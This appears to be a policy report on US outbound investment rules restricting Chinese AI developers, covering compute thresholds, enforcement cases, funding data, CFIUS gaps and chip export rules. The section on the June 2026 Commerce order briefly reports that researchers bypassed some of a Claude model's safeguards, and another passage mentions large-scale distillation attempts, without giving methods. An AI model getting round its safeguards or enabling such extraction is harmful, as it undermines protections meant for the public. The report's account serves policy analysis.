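Parameters are the numbers adjusted during a model's training, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only these active parameters.

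The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two figures by six gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. On compute alone, an American could have bought private shares in DeepSeek and reported the purchase. A model with the same number of active parameters would need about 45 trillion training tokens, three times as many, to reach the ban threshold of 10^25.

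The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3 and some hypothetical systems, assuming that a Chinese company on no US government list developed each one and that no exception applies.

| System | Training operations | Investment in its developer under Part 850 | Under Part 851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model with 1 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Outside the program | Banned |
| Chatbot model with 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Reportable | Banned |
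| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Reportable | Banned |
| Model with 20 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens of DNA sequence | 1.2 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| Model with 100 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned |
| Small model for controlling warehouse robots | 10^20 | Reportable | Banned |

An estimate like this is enough when a model is far from a threshold. Near a threshold, the investor needs the company's records, and even those may not be enough, because the definitions in Part 850 do not explain how to count abandoned training runs or the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A company could report 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations for the same model, depending on what it included.

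The ban in Part 850 starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the export-control entry that made some closed American models critical technologies for CFIUS. Neither figure measures what a model can do, because a developer with better data or methods can get more capability from the same number of operations. Part 850 directs the Treasury to reassess its compute thresholds periodically.

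### The proposed ban on investing in AI developers

The Treasury has proposed dropping the thresholds, along with the category of AI investments that only have to be reported. Under Part 851, a covered investment would be banned if the covered foreign person developed any AI system, whatever its size or purpose.

The proposal's term "SI system" follows Executive Order 14434, the September order on the "super intelligence" label. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute. The breadth of the ban therefore comes from the Treasury's definitions. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send the President draft legislation with a new definition of "super intelligence". If Congress enacted it, the legislation could affect laws that rely on the present definition of AI.

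An SI system would include a model and any application, tool or equipment that runs on one. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists robots, self-driving vehicles and "agentic harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps. A company would be a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model, for instance by building an agent on it. The only express exception is for using an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes, which may include fine-tuning it.

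The definition of "develop" would also include work done with affiliates, meaning companies under the same control, and "high-level oversight, direction, approval, conceptual input, or strategic planning". A holding company in Beijing that employs no engineers could therefore count as an AI developer if its directors approve a subsidiary's research plan.

The Treasury, as quoted by Holland & Knight, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", and the second is that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate". DeepSeek-V3 supports the first reason, since an American could legally have funded it even though it rivaled leading American systems when it came out. The second is plausible because the same general-purpose model can answer a customer's complaint or summarize intercepted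 messages.

Congress allowed this choice but did not require it. The COINS Act authorizes the Treasury to set technical parameters for banned and reportable AI technology, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* calls this discretion significant. The Treasury could have kept the present tiers, moved the thresholds, or banned only investment in companies that train their own models. A critic might argue that setting technical parameters means drawing some line between kinds of AI. The Treasury could answer that Congress authorized it to set parameters without specifying how many.

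### Benchmark's stake in Manus

In 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that built AI agents on other companies' models. Manus moved its legal home to Singapore and later agreed to be sold to Meta, and the Chinese government issued an order in response. The US Treasury reviewed Benchmark's investment, but Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved to Singapore.

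The first of two difficulties in applying Part 850 is deciding whether Manus was Chinese on the day Benchmark bought its shares. Even if it was registered in Singapore, Manus would count as Chinese if its managers ran it from China or if Chinese citizens without American residency owned at least half of it. An outsider would need the list of shareholders and a good idea of where the managers worked.

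It is also unclear whether Manus developed an AI system. It did not if it only sent requests to other companies' models and built software around the answers, because that left the models unchanged. If it fine-tuned a model and sold the result, that may have been a substantive modification, and the amount of computing would then matter. The most natural reading would count the computing used in the original training as well as in the fine-tuning. On that reading, fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would make Benchmark's investment reportable, and fine-tuning one trained with more than 10^25 operations would make it banned.

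Part 851 would remove the second difficulty, because building an agent on someone else's model is almost exactly the example lawyers give of enhancing or extending it. Benchmark would still need to know whether Manus was Chinese, but under broader tests that consider where the company did its main work and whether a Chinese person could direct it. If the founders were Chinese citizens who still ran the company, the investment would very probably be banned. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury widened "principal place of business" to prevent another case like this one.

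Because Part 850 would still govern older deals, the Treasury could not use Part 851 to reopen Benchmark's investment.

### Enforcement and the Amidi penalty

The Treasury Department received roughly 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and other individuals, and concerned chips as well as AI. The department also monitors deals that nobody reported or that may have been banned.

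In July 2026, the Treasury imposed its first penalty under the outbound investment rules, for a very small deal. It announced the penalty on 7 October. A Chinese fund owned by the American company Amidi had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, on 19 April 2025. Amidi is also the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Amidi did not notify the Treasury, which found the deal through its own monitoring and fined the company $200,000.

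National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the investment itself appears to have been legal. Amidi paid a penalty of more than twice the deal's $92,478 value because of a missing form. The maximum penalty is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. Twice the value of this deal was $184,956, so the $377,700 limit applied, and the fine was about 53% of it. The Treasury has not explained how it chose the amount.

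The same formula is a much greater threat to large deals, since the maximum penalty for a $50 million investment is $100 million. Part 851 would keep a similar limit but drop the language on criminal penalties, and the Treasury could force an investor to sell a banned stake. If Part 851 had been in force in April 2025, it would probably have banned the Noematrix investment outright, because its proposed definition of an SI system includes AI-controlled robots.

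The case shows that a small deal by a foreign subsidiary can come to the Treasury's attention, though one case is little evidence of how often investors break the rules. Mondaq's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) lists factors the Treasury weighs in deciding whether to act, including whether the violation was deliberate, how much it threatened national security, and how well the company cooperated. The COINS Act also directs the Treasury to set up a program for finding deals that investors should have reported.

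### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious objection to the ban is that it is too broad. Holland & Knight expects it to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product. A hotel-booking company that sells a travel assistant built on someone else's model would be treated the same as one that writes missile-targeting software.

The Treasury says it can no longer reliably separate the two. That is a good reason to cover companies that train general-purpose models, for which a compute threshold gives a false sense of precision. The case for covering the hotel-booking company is weaker, because its investors could find out fairly easily that it had trained no model. A narrower rule could ban investment in companies that train or substantively modify general-purpose models and require notice of investment in companies that build products on them. The Treasury "particularly welcomes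 feedback" on alternatives that would serve the same goal.

A notice tier would also keep officials informed. Today, an American who invests in a Chinese company with a mid-sized model must notify the Treasury. The proposal would ban these investments, and anyone who made one illegally would not report it, so the Treasury would depend more on tips and its own monitoring.

Business groups made broader objections in 2024, when the Treasury was consulting on what became Part 850. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies active in China, wanted any later expansion of the rules to follow careful consultation and apply only to future deals. USCBC (2024) also urged restraint and warned against copying China's system, which requires approval or notice for overseas investment in loosely defined areas. The Treasury has met the request about future deals and opened the proposal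 to comment, but a ban on investing in any developer of any AI system does not seem restrained.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, said its members were "increasingly concerned about the unilateral nature" of the rule (SIA 2024). If a European fund can make an investment that an American fund has to refuse, the American fund loses the business and the Chinese company may still get its money. Rhodium Group expects Washington to respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar rules. It also describes a concern that the rules make American staff a liability for foreign investors. A fund in London, for example, may prefer not to hire an American partner who has to sit out any discussion of a Chinese AI company.

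Jason Chipman of the law firm WilmerHale told Wiseman and Tang that investors would need more substantial compliance programs. The flat ban would spare them from counting training operations, but they would have to decide whether a product "enhances or extends" a model, a test with no numerical threshold. A spreadsheet company that adds a button for summarizing a table with someone else's model has arguably extended what the model can do, and its investors could get only a non-binding opinion on whether the Treasury agrees.

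## Whether outbound limits hold back foreign AI developers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the October 2026 proposal would stop adversaries from using American investment to develop critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). That depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American investors and how easily they can replace them. The leading developers seem able to replace the money, but it is much less clear whether they can replace the advice and contacts that come with it.

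### Money and the help that comes with it

Biden's 2023 order addressed both American investors' money and the help that comes with it. Cash from a Chinese city's investment fund pays salaries just as well, but the fund probably can't introduce a founder to a former Google research director or a first customer in Texas.

This help matters most when a company is young. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reports that more than 90% of American investment in Chinese AI companies is made at the venture stage, when a well-known investor's name can persuade engineers to take a small company seriously. DeepSeek is famous enough that it doesn't need an investor's name to attract engineers.

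If Chinese developers mainly need money, the rules work only if they reduce total funding. But if the developers benefit mainly from investors' help, $2 million from a well-connected fund could be worth more to them than $200 million from a passive one, and losing that $2 million would barely change total funding.

### How much American money was at stake

In the most detailed count, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that 167 American investors joined 401 deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all such deals, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of everything the companies raised.

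Americans contributed less than the $40.2 billion total, because CSET counted the full value of every round that an American joined. If an American fund put $10 million into a $500 million round, CSET counted all $500 million. DP Tribune's *US firms pumping billions into China's AI sector* notes that CSET could not determine how much of the total came from Americans. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* reports that 71% of deal value involved no American investor, but that can't be right if rounds with American investors made up 37% of deal value, because the two shares would add up to 108%.

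Using records from the data firm PitchBook, Tng and George (2026) find in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* that rounds with any foreign investor made up only 9% to 10% of venture investment in Chinese AI at their peak, between 2018 and 2021. That is about a quarter of CSET's 37% figure for American investors alone. CSET also counted some deals outside venture capital, and the two databases may differ in whether they count the Chinese arm of an American venture firm as American. Comparing CSET's figure from before the rules with PitchBook's latest number would therefore show a fall that mostly reflects the change of database, not the effect of the rules.

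### Before and after the rules

American venture investment in China fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion soon afterwards, years before the outbound program existed, according to Rhodium Group figures that Park reported in the newspaper Asia Economy. The figures cover start-ups of every kind. Rhodium Group blamed both a cooler market for Chinese technology and the trade war.

For AI companies alone, PitchBook's records allow a rough comparison across the dates that matter. The last column multiplies the two before it.

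| Period | Outbound rules | Venture investment in Chinese AI | Share in rounds with a foreign investor | Value of those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | $23.3 billion | At most about 10% | At most about $2.3 billion |
| 2023 | Biden's order in August | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | Part 850 in force | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | Part 850 in force | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | $2.0 billion |

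Investment had already dropped to $12.1 billion in 2022, so almost three-quarters of the fall between 2021 and 2023 came before the year of Biden's order. Chinese investors must have pulled back too, because foreigners had taken part in such a small share of the market. Poor returns probably contributed more to the fall than the order did. The value of exits (the listings and sales that let investors turn shares into cash) fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $15.3 billion in 2022. Tng and George also find that the median wait for an exit grew from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten in 2025.

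The foreign share almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, even though Part 850 took effect in between. That doesn't prove the rules failed, because "foreign" includes investors from Singapore and the Gulf, who may have arrived as Americans left. The 2026 figure is even less reliable, because a single funding round as large as the $2 billion that Rokid, a maker of augmented-reality devices, raised in January would be enough to produce it.

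China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025) cites data from the firm Dealroom for the first quarter under Part 850. Americans supplied less than 2% of the $6.9 billion that Chinese technology start-ups raised, or under $140 million. That amount is very small, but it covers all technology, not only AI, and can't show a change without a matching figure from before the rules.

Some American investors probably left China because they expected the outbound limits. While the Treasury was still writing Part 850, S&P Global (2024) reported a second straight annual fall in American-backed venture rounds in China. It listed the planned limits as one cause, along with American subsidies for building factories at home and Beijing's funding of its own industries. S&P Global (2025) found that nine private funds focused on mainland China had raised just $350 million in six months, citing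 trade tensions and slower Chinese growth.

None of these datasets can isolate the effect of the rules. They record completed deals and leave out the ones lawyers stopped. The trade war, the weak market, Chinese policy and the American limits also pushed investment in the same direction during the same years.

### Who pays for Chinese models now

Much of the funding for Chinese AI developers does not appear in venture capital figures. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance train their own models and can pay for them with revenue from shopping, games and advertising, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. An American ban on private investment barely affects companies that fund research from their own profits.

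The start-ups have also kept raising large sums. Moonshot AI raised $1 billion in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, then $700 million in January 2026 at $10 billion. The American rules took effect between the two rounds. PitchBook also lists a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025 and $567 million for the model developer StepFun in January 2026. Government-linked investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018.

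Stock markets are another source of capital. In January 2026, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days of each other and raised a combined $2.4 billion. That is slightly more than the highest possible total for 2021 funding rounds that included a foreign investor.

Chinese developers have far less money than their American rivals. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 was about six times all the venture investment that PitchBook recorded in Chinese AI in 2025. American venture investors put about $124 billion into AI companies worldwide that year, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Sending 5% of that to China would have increased Chinese AI venture funding by more than half. Nobody knows whether investors would have wanted to do so, but supporters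 of the rules can fairly argue that American investment in China looks unimportant partly because investors have spent years expecting a ban.

### Listed shares and money from other countries

National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that the wider ban would mainly affect private deals, including those shortly before a listing, and stakes with governance rights, because the exception for publicly traded shares would remain. An American fund barred from a Chinese developer's private funding round could still buy its shares once they trade in Hong Kong, unless some other sanction applies.

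Someone who buys shares on an exchange pays the previous shareholder, not the company. Strong demand still helps the company by raising the price at which it can issue new shares, and early backers who cash out can fund new start-ups. Buyers of listed shares rarely give managers advice or introductions, so the exception for these purchases is easier to defend if the aim is to withhold help than if it is to withhold money. The proposed exception for underwriters fits the aim of withholding help less well, since a bank that takes a developer public introduces it to large investors around the world.

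Private investors from other countries could also replace American ones. Luong, who co-wrote the CSET study, told Fox Business that the United States needed to talk to its allies about this "backfilling". In 2022, when Congress was considering outbound screening, Rhodium Group's *An Outbound Investment Screening* noted that only a handful of advanced economies had limits of this kind on particular industries.

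Most allies do not seem to have adopted outbound limits since then. The European Commission asked EU governments in January 2025 to review outbound investment in AI, chips and quantum technology, but it banned nothing. The EU's newer reform covers inbound investment. According to Mondaq's *Shaping Investments Into EU Strategic Sectors* (2026), the revised regulation, which negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025, would make every member state screen foreign investment in some general-purpose AI. This could stop a Chinese fund from buying a developer in Paris. It would not stop European investors, such as a French fund, from backing a developer in Hangzhou.

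Neither the United Kingdom nor Japan had a comparable ban in 2025. At the end of October 2026, Rhodium Group still expected Washington to use its trade deals to push partners to adopt similar limits, which suggests that most had not yet done so. A London fund can supply both money and contacts, so gaps among allies weaken the American theory that outbound limits deny foreign developers both.

### China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus

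A Chinese start-up can also try to escape restrictions by moving abroad. Manus, the agent start-up backed by Benchmark, moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. By then Manus reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and Meta had begun building Manus's technology into the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. The deal had little formal connection to China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* identifies the buyer as a Delaware company and the acquired business as Singaporean.

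On 27 April 2026, an office of China's National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any particular company. It takes this as a sign that officials were looking past the Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it.

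Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) describes China's block on Meta's acquisition of Manus as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under its 2021 security review rules. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) calls it the first public use of the review mechanism in any industry. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also called the step uncommon and linked it to critical technology, data security and how the company had restructured its capital.

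An American company that wants to buy a relocated Chinese start-up now has good reason to get Beijing's clearance before it pays or connects any systems. Meta had started using Manus's technology four months before the order. Such an order can reverse the transfer of shares and money, but engineers keep what they have already learned, as they do when CFIUS unwinds a completed deal.

The founders also took a personal risk. Chinese officials called Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters sources cited by Quartz (2026). In April, the planning agency said it would examine foreign investment, particularly American, in Chinese AI companies much more closely. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders.

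Selling a start-up to a large American company is one of the main ways a venture fund earns its return. If the Chinese government can block such a sale, the start-up is worth less to an American fund even when American rules allow the investment. A fall in American investment after April 2026 could therefore come from Chinese policy, American policy or both, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the American rules.

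The two governments could also both classify a company as Chinese, but for opposite purposes. Part 851 could bar American investors from backing a start-up like Manus because it is Chinese, and Beijing has already blocked an American buyer from acquiring Manus for the same reason.

### The dispute over a ban on all AI investment

Supporters of the October proposal argue that capital can speed up military capability as much as technology transfer does. Craig Singleton, who made that comparison, also told Wiseman and Tang that the rule signals to markets that Washington is watching which capabilities American money helps to build. According to the Treasury Department, Congress similarly found in the COINS Act that some limits were necessary because American investment in dual-use technology can benefit an adversary's military modernization, surveillance and human rights abuses.

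The case for covering young companies is stronger than it looks from funding totals alone. A start-up with ten employees may need an experienced investor's advice far more than Alibaba does. Officials can't know which start-up will matter in five years, and a later order can't undo what an investor has already taught a founder about running a research team.

Opponents of the ban argue that it hurts Americans more than it hurts China. American funds would lose both the returns and their knowledge of the Chinese industry. A board member at a Shanghai robotics company learns which chips the company can buy, which of its products fail and whom it is trying to hire. The best Chinese developers can still raise money from their parent companies, state funds and the Hong Kong exchange.

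Investors usually learn about a company through the same relationship they use to help it. A fund with a board seat and weekly calls to the founder will learn a lot, but its advice is also the hardest to replace. A passive fund is easy to replace and learns little. Critics of outbound limits therefore can't assume that the typical American investor gives China almost nothing and still brings home valuable knowledge.

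Current evidence suggests that a flat ban would probably have little effect on the largest Chinese developers. It could do more harm to young companies that want foreign customers and experienced backers, but many of these make ordinary commercial products with no obvious military use, which adds to the case for a narrower rule. The evidence is not a strong argument for letting Americans fund companies that train general-purpose models, because it does not show that American help is useless to them.

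### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers would first need to know how much of each funding round came from Americans and what rights those investors received. The whole-round totals from CSET and PitchBook do not show either.

Researchers could compare AI with biotechnology, which Part 850 doesn't cover. If American investment in Chinese AI dropped sharply after January 2025 while investment in Chinese biotechnology held steady, Part 850 would be a likely cause. Part 851 would also cover much of biotechnology, so this comparison works only for deals made before Part 851 takes effect.

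Researchers could measure the value of American investors' help by comparing Chinese start-ups that had American investors before 2023 with start-ups that did not. They could track how quickly the companies in each group hired senior engineers, found foreign customers and raised their next funding round after American investors stopped taking part. The two groups would have to be alike in other ways, because American funds may have picked the most promising companies.

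Another test would compare developers just below and just above the current compute threshold for a ban. But few companies are that close to the threshold, and a flat ban would remove the threshold altogether.

Even clear evidence that the rules slowed Chinese start-ups wouldn't show that the rules slowed the Chinese military. Researchers would also need to know which affected companies supply the armed forces or the security services, and whether those customers switched to another supplier.

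### What the program means for American developers

The outbound program restricts American frontier developers only as investors. The proposed ban would bar OpenAI from taking private stakes in Chinese AI developers, forming joint ventures with them, or opening its own AI research laboratory in Shanghai.

Part 850 exempts the purchase of every Chinese-held interest in a company, as long as the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. An American developer that bought a relocated start-up outright and kept its work out of China might therefore comply with the Treasury's rules but still need permission from Beijing.

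The program does not affect how the developer raises money from Abu Dhabi, whom it hires in California, or how it trains and releases a model.

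## Foreign access that involves no investment

A foreign company can get much of what a frontier AI developer offers without owning any part of the developer. Neither investment program covers most of the routes below, because CFIUS review requires a foreign investment in a US business and the outbound program requires an American investment in a foreign one.

| Route | Does CFIUS apply? | Does the outbound program apply? | Main limits from elsewhere |
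|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model as a customer | No | No | The developer's terms; possibly an export order |
| Training another model on its outputs | No | No | The developer's terms and technical defenses |
| Downloading open weights | No | No | Almost none after publication |
| Licensing the technology | Only if the licensee in effect takes over a US business | Not for a license alone, but a joint venture with a Chinese partner may count | Export controls, if they cover the technology |
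| Renting US computing power | No | No | Export rules on chips |
| Working at the developer | Only if an investor places the employee as part of a reviewable deal | No | Export rules on releasing technology to foreign nationals |
| Hosting the model abroad | No | Only if the developer invests in a covered firm or starts its own AI operation in China | Export rules on chips |
| Theft | No | No | Criminal law and the developer's security |

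### Customers, copies and published weights

A bank in Frankfurt that pays to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, sends prompts over the internet and gets answers back. It acquires no part of Anthropic, so CFIUS has nothing to review, however much the bank spends.

A customer can also use a model's answers to train a competing model, which is called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) describes how Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts in October 2026 and introduced new technical defenses. As of mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over such allegations, and a listing would not necessarily stop them from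 querying a model.

Open weights are even easier to get. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, anyone with enough computing power could run them, and US export rules generally exclude published software and technology. If a developer publishes its weights, a mitigation agreement that keeps a foreign fund away from them no longer protects them.

### Why CFIUS does not cover most licenses and foreign joint ventures

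Congress considered giving CFIUS power over some technology transfers that involved no investment. Senator John Cornyn's original FIRRMA bill, S. 2098 of November 2017, would have covered contributions of both intellectual property and related support by an American critical technology company to a foreign person through any type of arrangement, such as a joint venture. The bill exempted ordinary customer relationships. Under the bill, CFIUS could have reviewed an arrangement in which a developer with a critical technology licensed its training methods to a foreign partner and sent engineers to help.

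Supporters argued that Chinese companies were using joint ventures to obtain know-how they could not get by buying American firms. IBM and other companies replied that export controls already covered such transfers and that CFIUS would be swamped with routine commercial deals. In May 2018, committees in both chambers removed the clause.

The final law, enacted that August, does not contain it. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in the same defense bill. Section 1758 of that act requires officials to use information from CFIUS cases when they identify emerging and foundational technologies. Commerce may also require a joint venture that applies for a license to name the significant owners of its foreign partners.

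Under the current CFIUS rules, a joint venture is a covered transaction if one partner contributes a US business and a foreign person could control that business through the venture. This test would cover an American developer that put its San Francisco research division into a venture controlled by a Saudi partner, but not a developer that kept the division and only licensed a model to a new company in Riyadh.

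This division of labor works only if Commerce controls the technology. On 19 November 2026, Commerce removed its list entry for the weights of large closed models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The developer in this example would therefore no longer need a license just because it had used a lot of computing to train the model. Restrictions on particular users and uses would still apply, so it could not freely send the weights to a Chinese military laboratory.

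### Rented chips and data centers abroad

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but appeared able to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

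The bureau's rule of 19 November changed this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips abroad if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The license requirement applies again if an existing data center starts providing such customers with more than the set amount.

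The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek says it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, on a version of the H100 with the same score. That training would take about five months on 760 such chips. The new limit would therefore slow a Chinese developer that depended on rented chips, but the developer could still train a model of that size.

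Officials add up what Chinese customers receive across linked data centers, with no exception for American operators. The rule exempts systems used only to rank or recommend existing products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the license requirement covers exports to foreign countries. It would therefore seem not to apply to a Chinese company that rented chips inside the United States.

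The bureau also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal under a 2023 rule, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which runs both investment programs, therefore turned to export controls for a problem that neither program covered.

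An American developer that hosts its own model abroad sends the weights out of the country. Since the removal of the list entry, the government has controlled such projects mainly through the chips. Commerce now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except when the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has a US parent and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. An Abu Dhabi fund can buy ordinary shares in an American developer without CFIUS review, while that developer may need a license for the chips in an Abu Dhabi data center.

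CFIUS could still affect where a developer hosts its model weights if the developer had a foreign investor whose deal CFIUS could review. It could require the weights to stay in the United States if moving them would help that investor get access. It has no comparable power over a developer that rents data center space in Malaysia but has no such investor.

### Employees, personal data and theft

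Hiring a foreign researcher is not a covered transaction. But export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Unlike the CFIUS regulations, the deemed export rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign, so a researcher with a green card could work on a controlled model without an export license.

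A separate Justice Department rule, Part 202 of Title 28, has restricted foreign access to Americans' bulk sensitive personal data since April 2025. It bans some transfers to China and five other countries, or to people and companies tied to them, and sets security requirements for other transfers. It covers employment and supplier contracts as well as investments. The threshold for health data is 10,000 Americans, compared with one million people in the usual CFIUS test. An AI developer that hired an engineer living in China to maintain chat logs might have to follow the rule even if it had no foreign investment. The rule does not protect model weights or training methods.

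Neither investment program covers theft that involves no investment. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with two companies in China. He had access through his job. CFIUS can require better security as a condition of a foreign deal, but companies without such a deal depend on their own precautions and on criminal law.

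### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. The order did not create a mandatory license (HSF Kramer, 2026). A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

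Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

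In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen only what it considered a narrow bypass that exposed minor software flaws. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, instead likened the result of the bypass to an operable cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

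On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction on that model for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order did little to keep the capability from foreigners. But Anthropic had an interest in showing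 this, and the government has not published its own evidence.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic in February, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what would resolve it.

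### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce had often used private letters to impose license requirements, for instance on chip sales to China, but no earlier letter had barred every foreign national from a commercial AI model. The main legal question was whether someone who types a prompt and reads the reply receives an export.

Three opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued between 2009 and 2014 suggest that giving foreign users remote access to a model is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau had consistently held that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau also stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security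 Act to give the bureau power over remote access, a step that would make little sense if the bureau already had that power. The bill has not become law.

Commerce has two plausible replies. One is that access to a model's answers might amount to a slow release of the model, if a foreign laboratory can copy its abilities by asking enough questions, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because export law does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

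The other reply is that the models' answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Export law defines technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein made this argument before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter weakened the argument, because Commerce had restricted the two models as a whole and had not identified any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone build.

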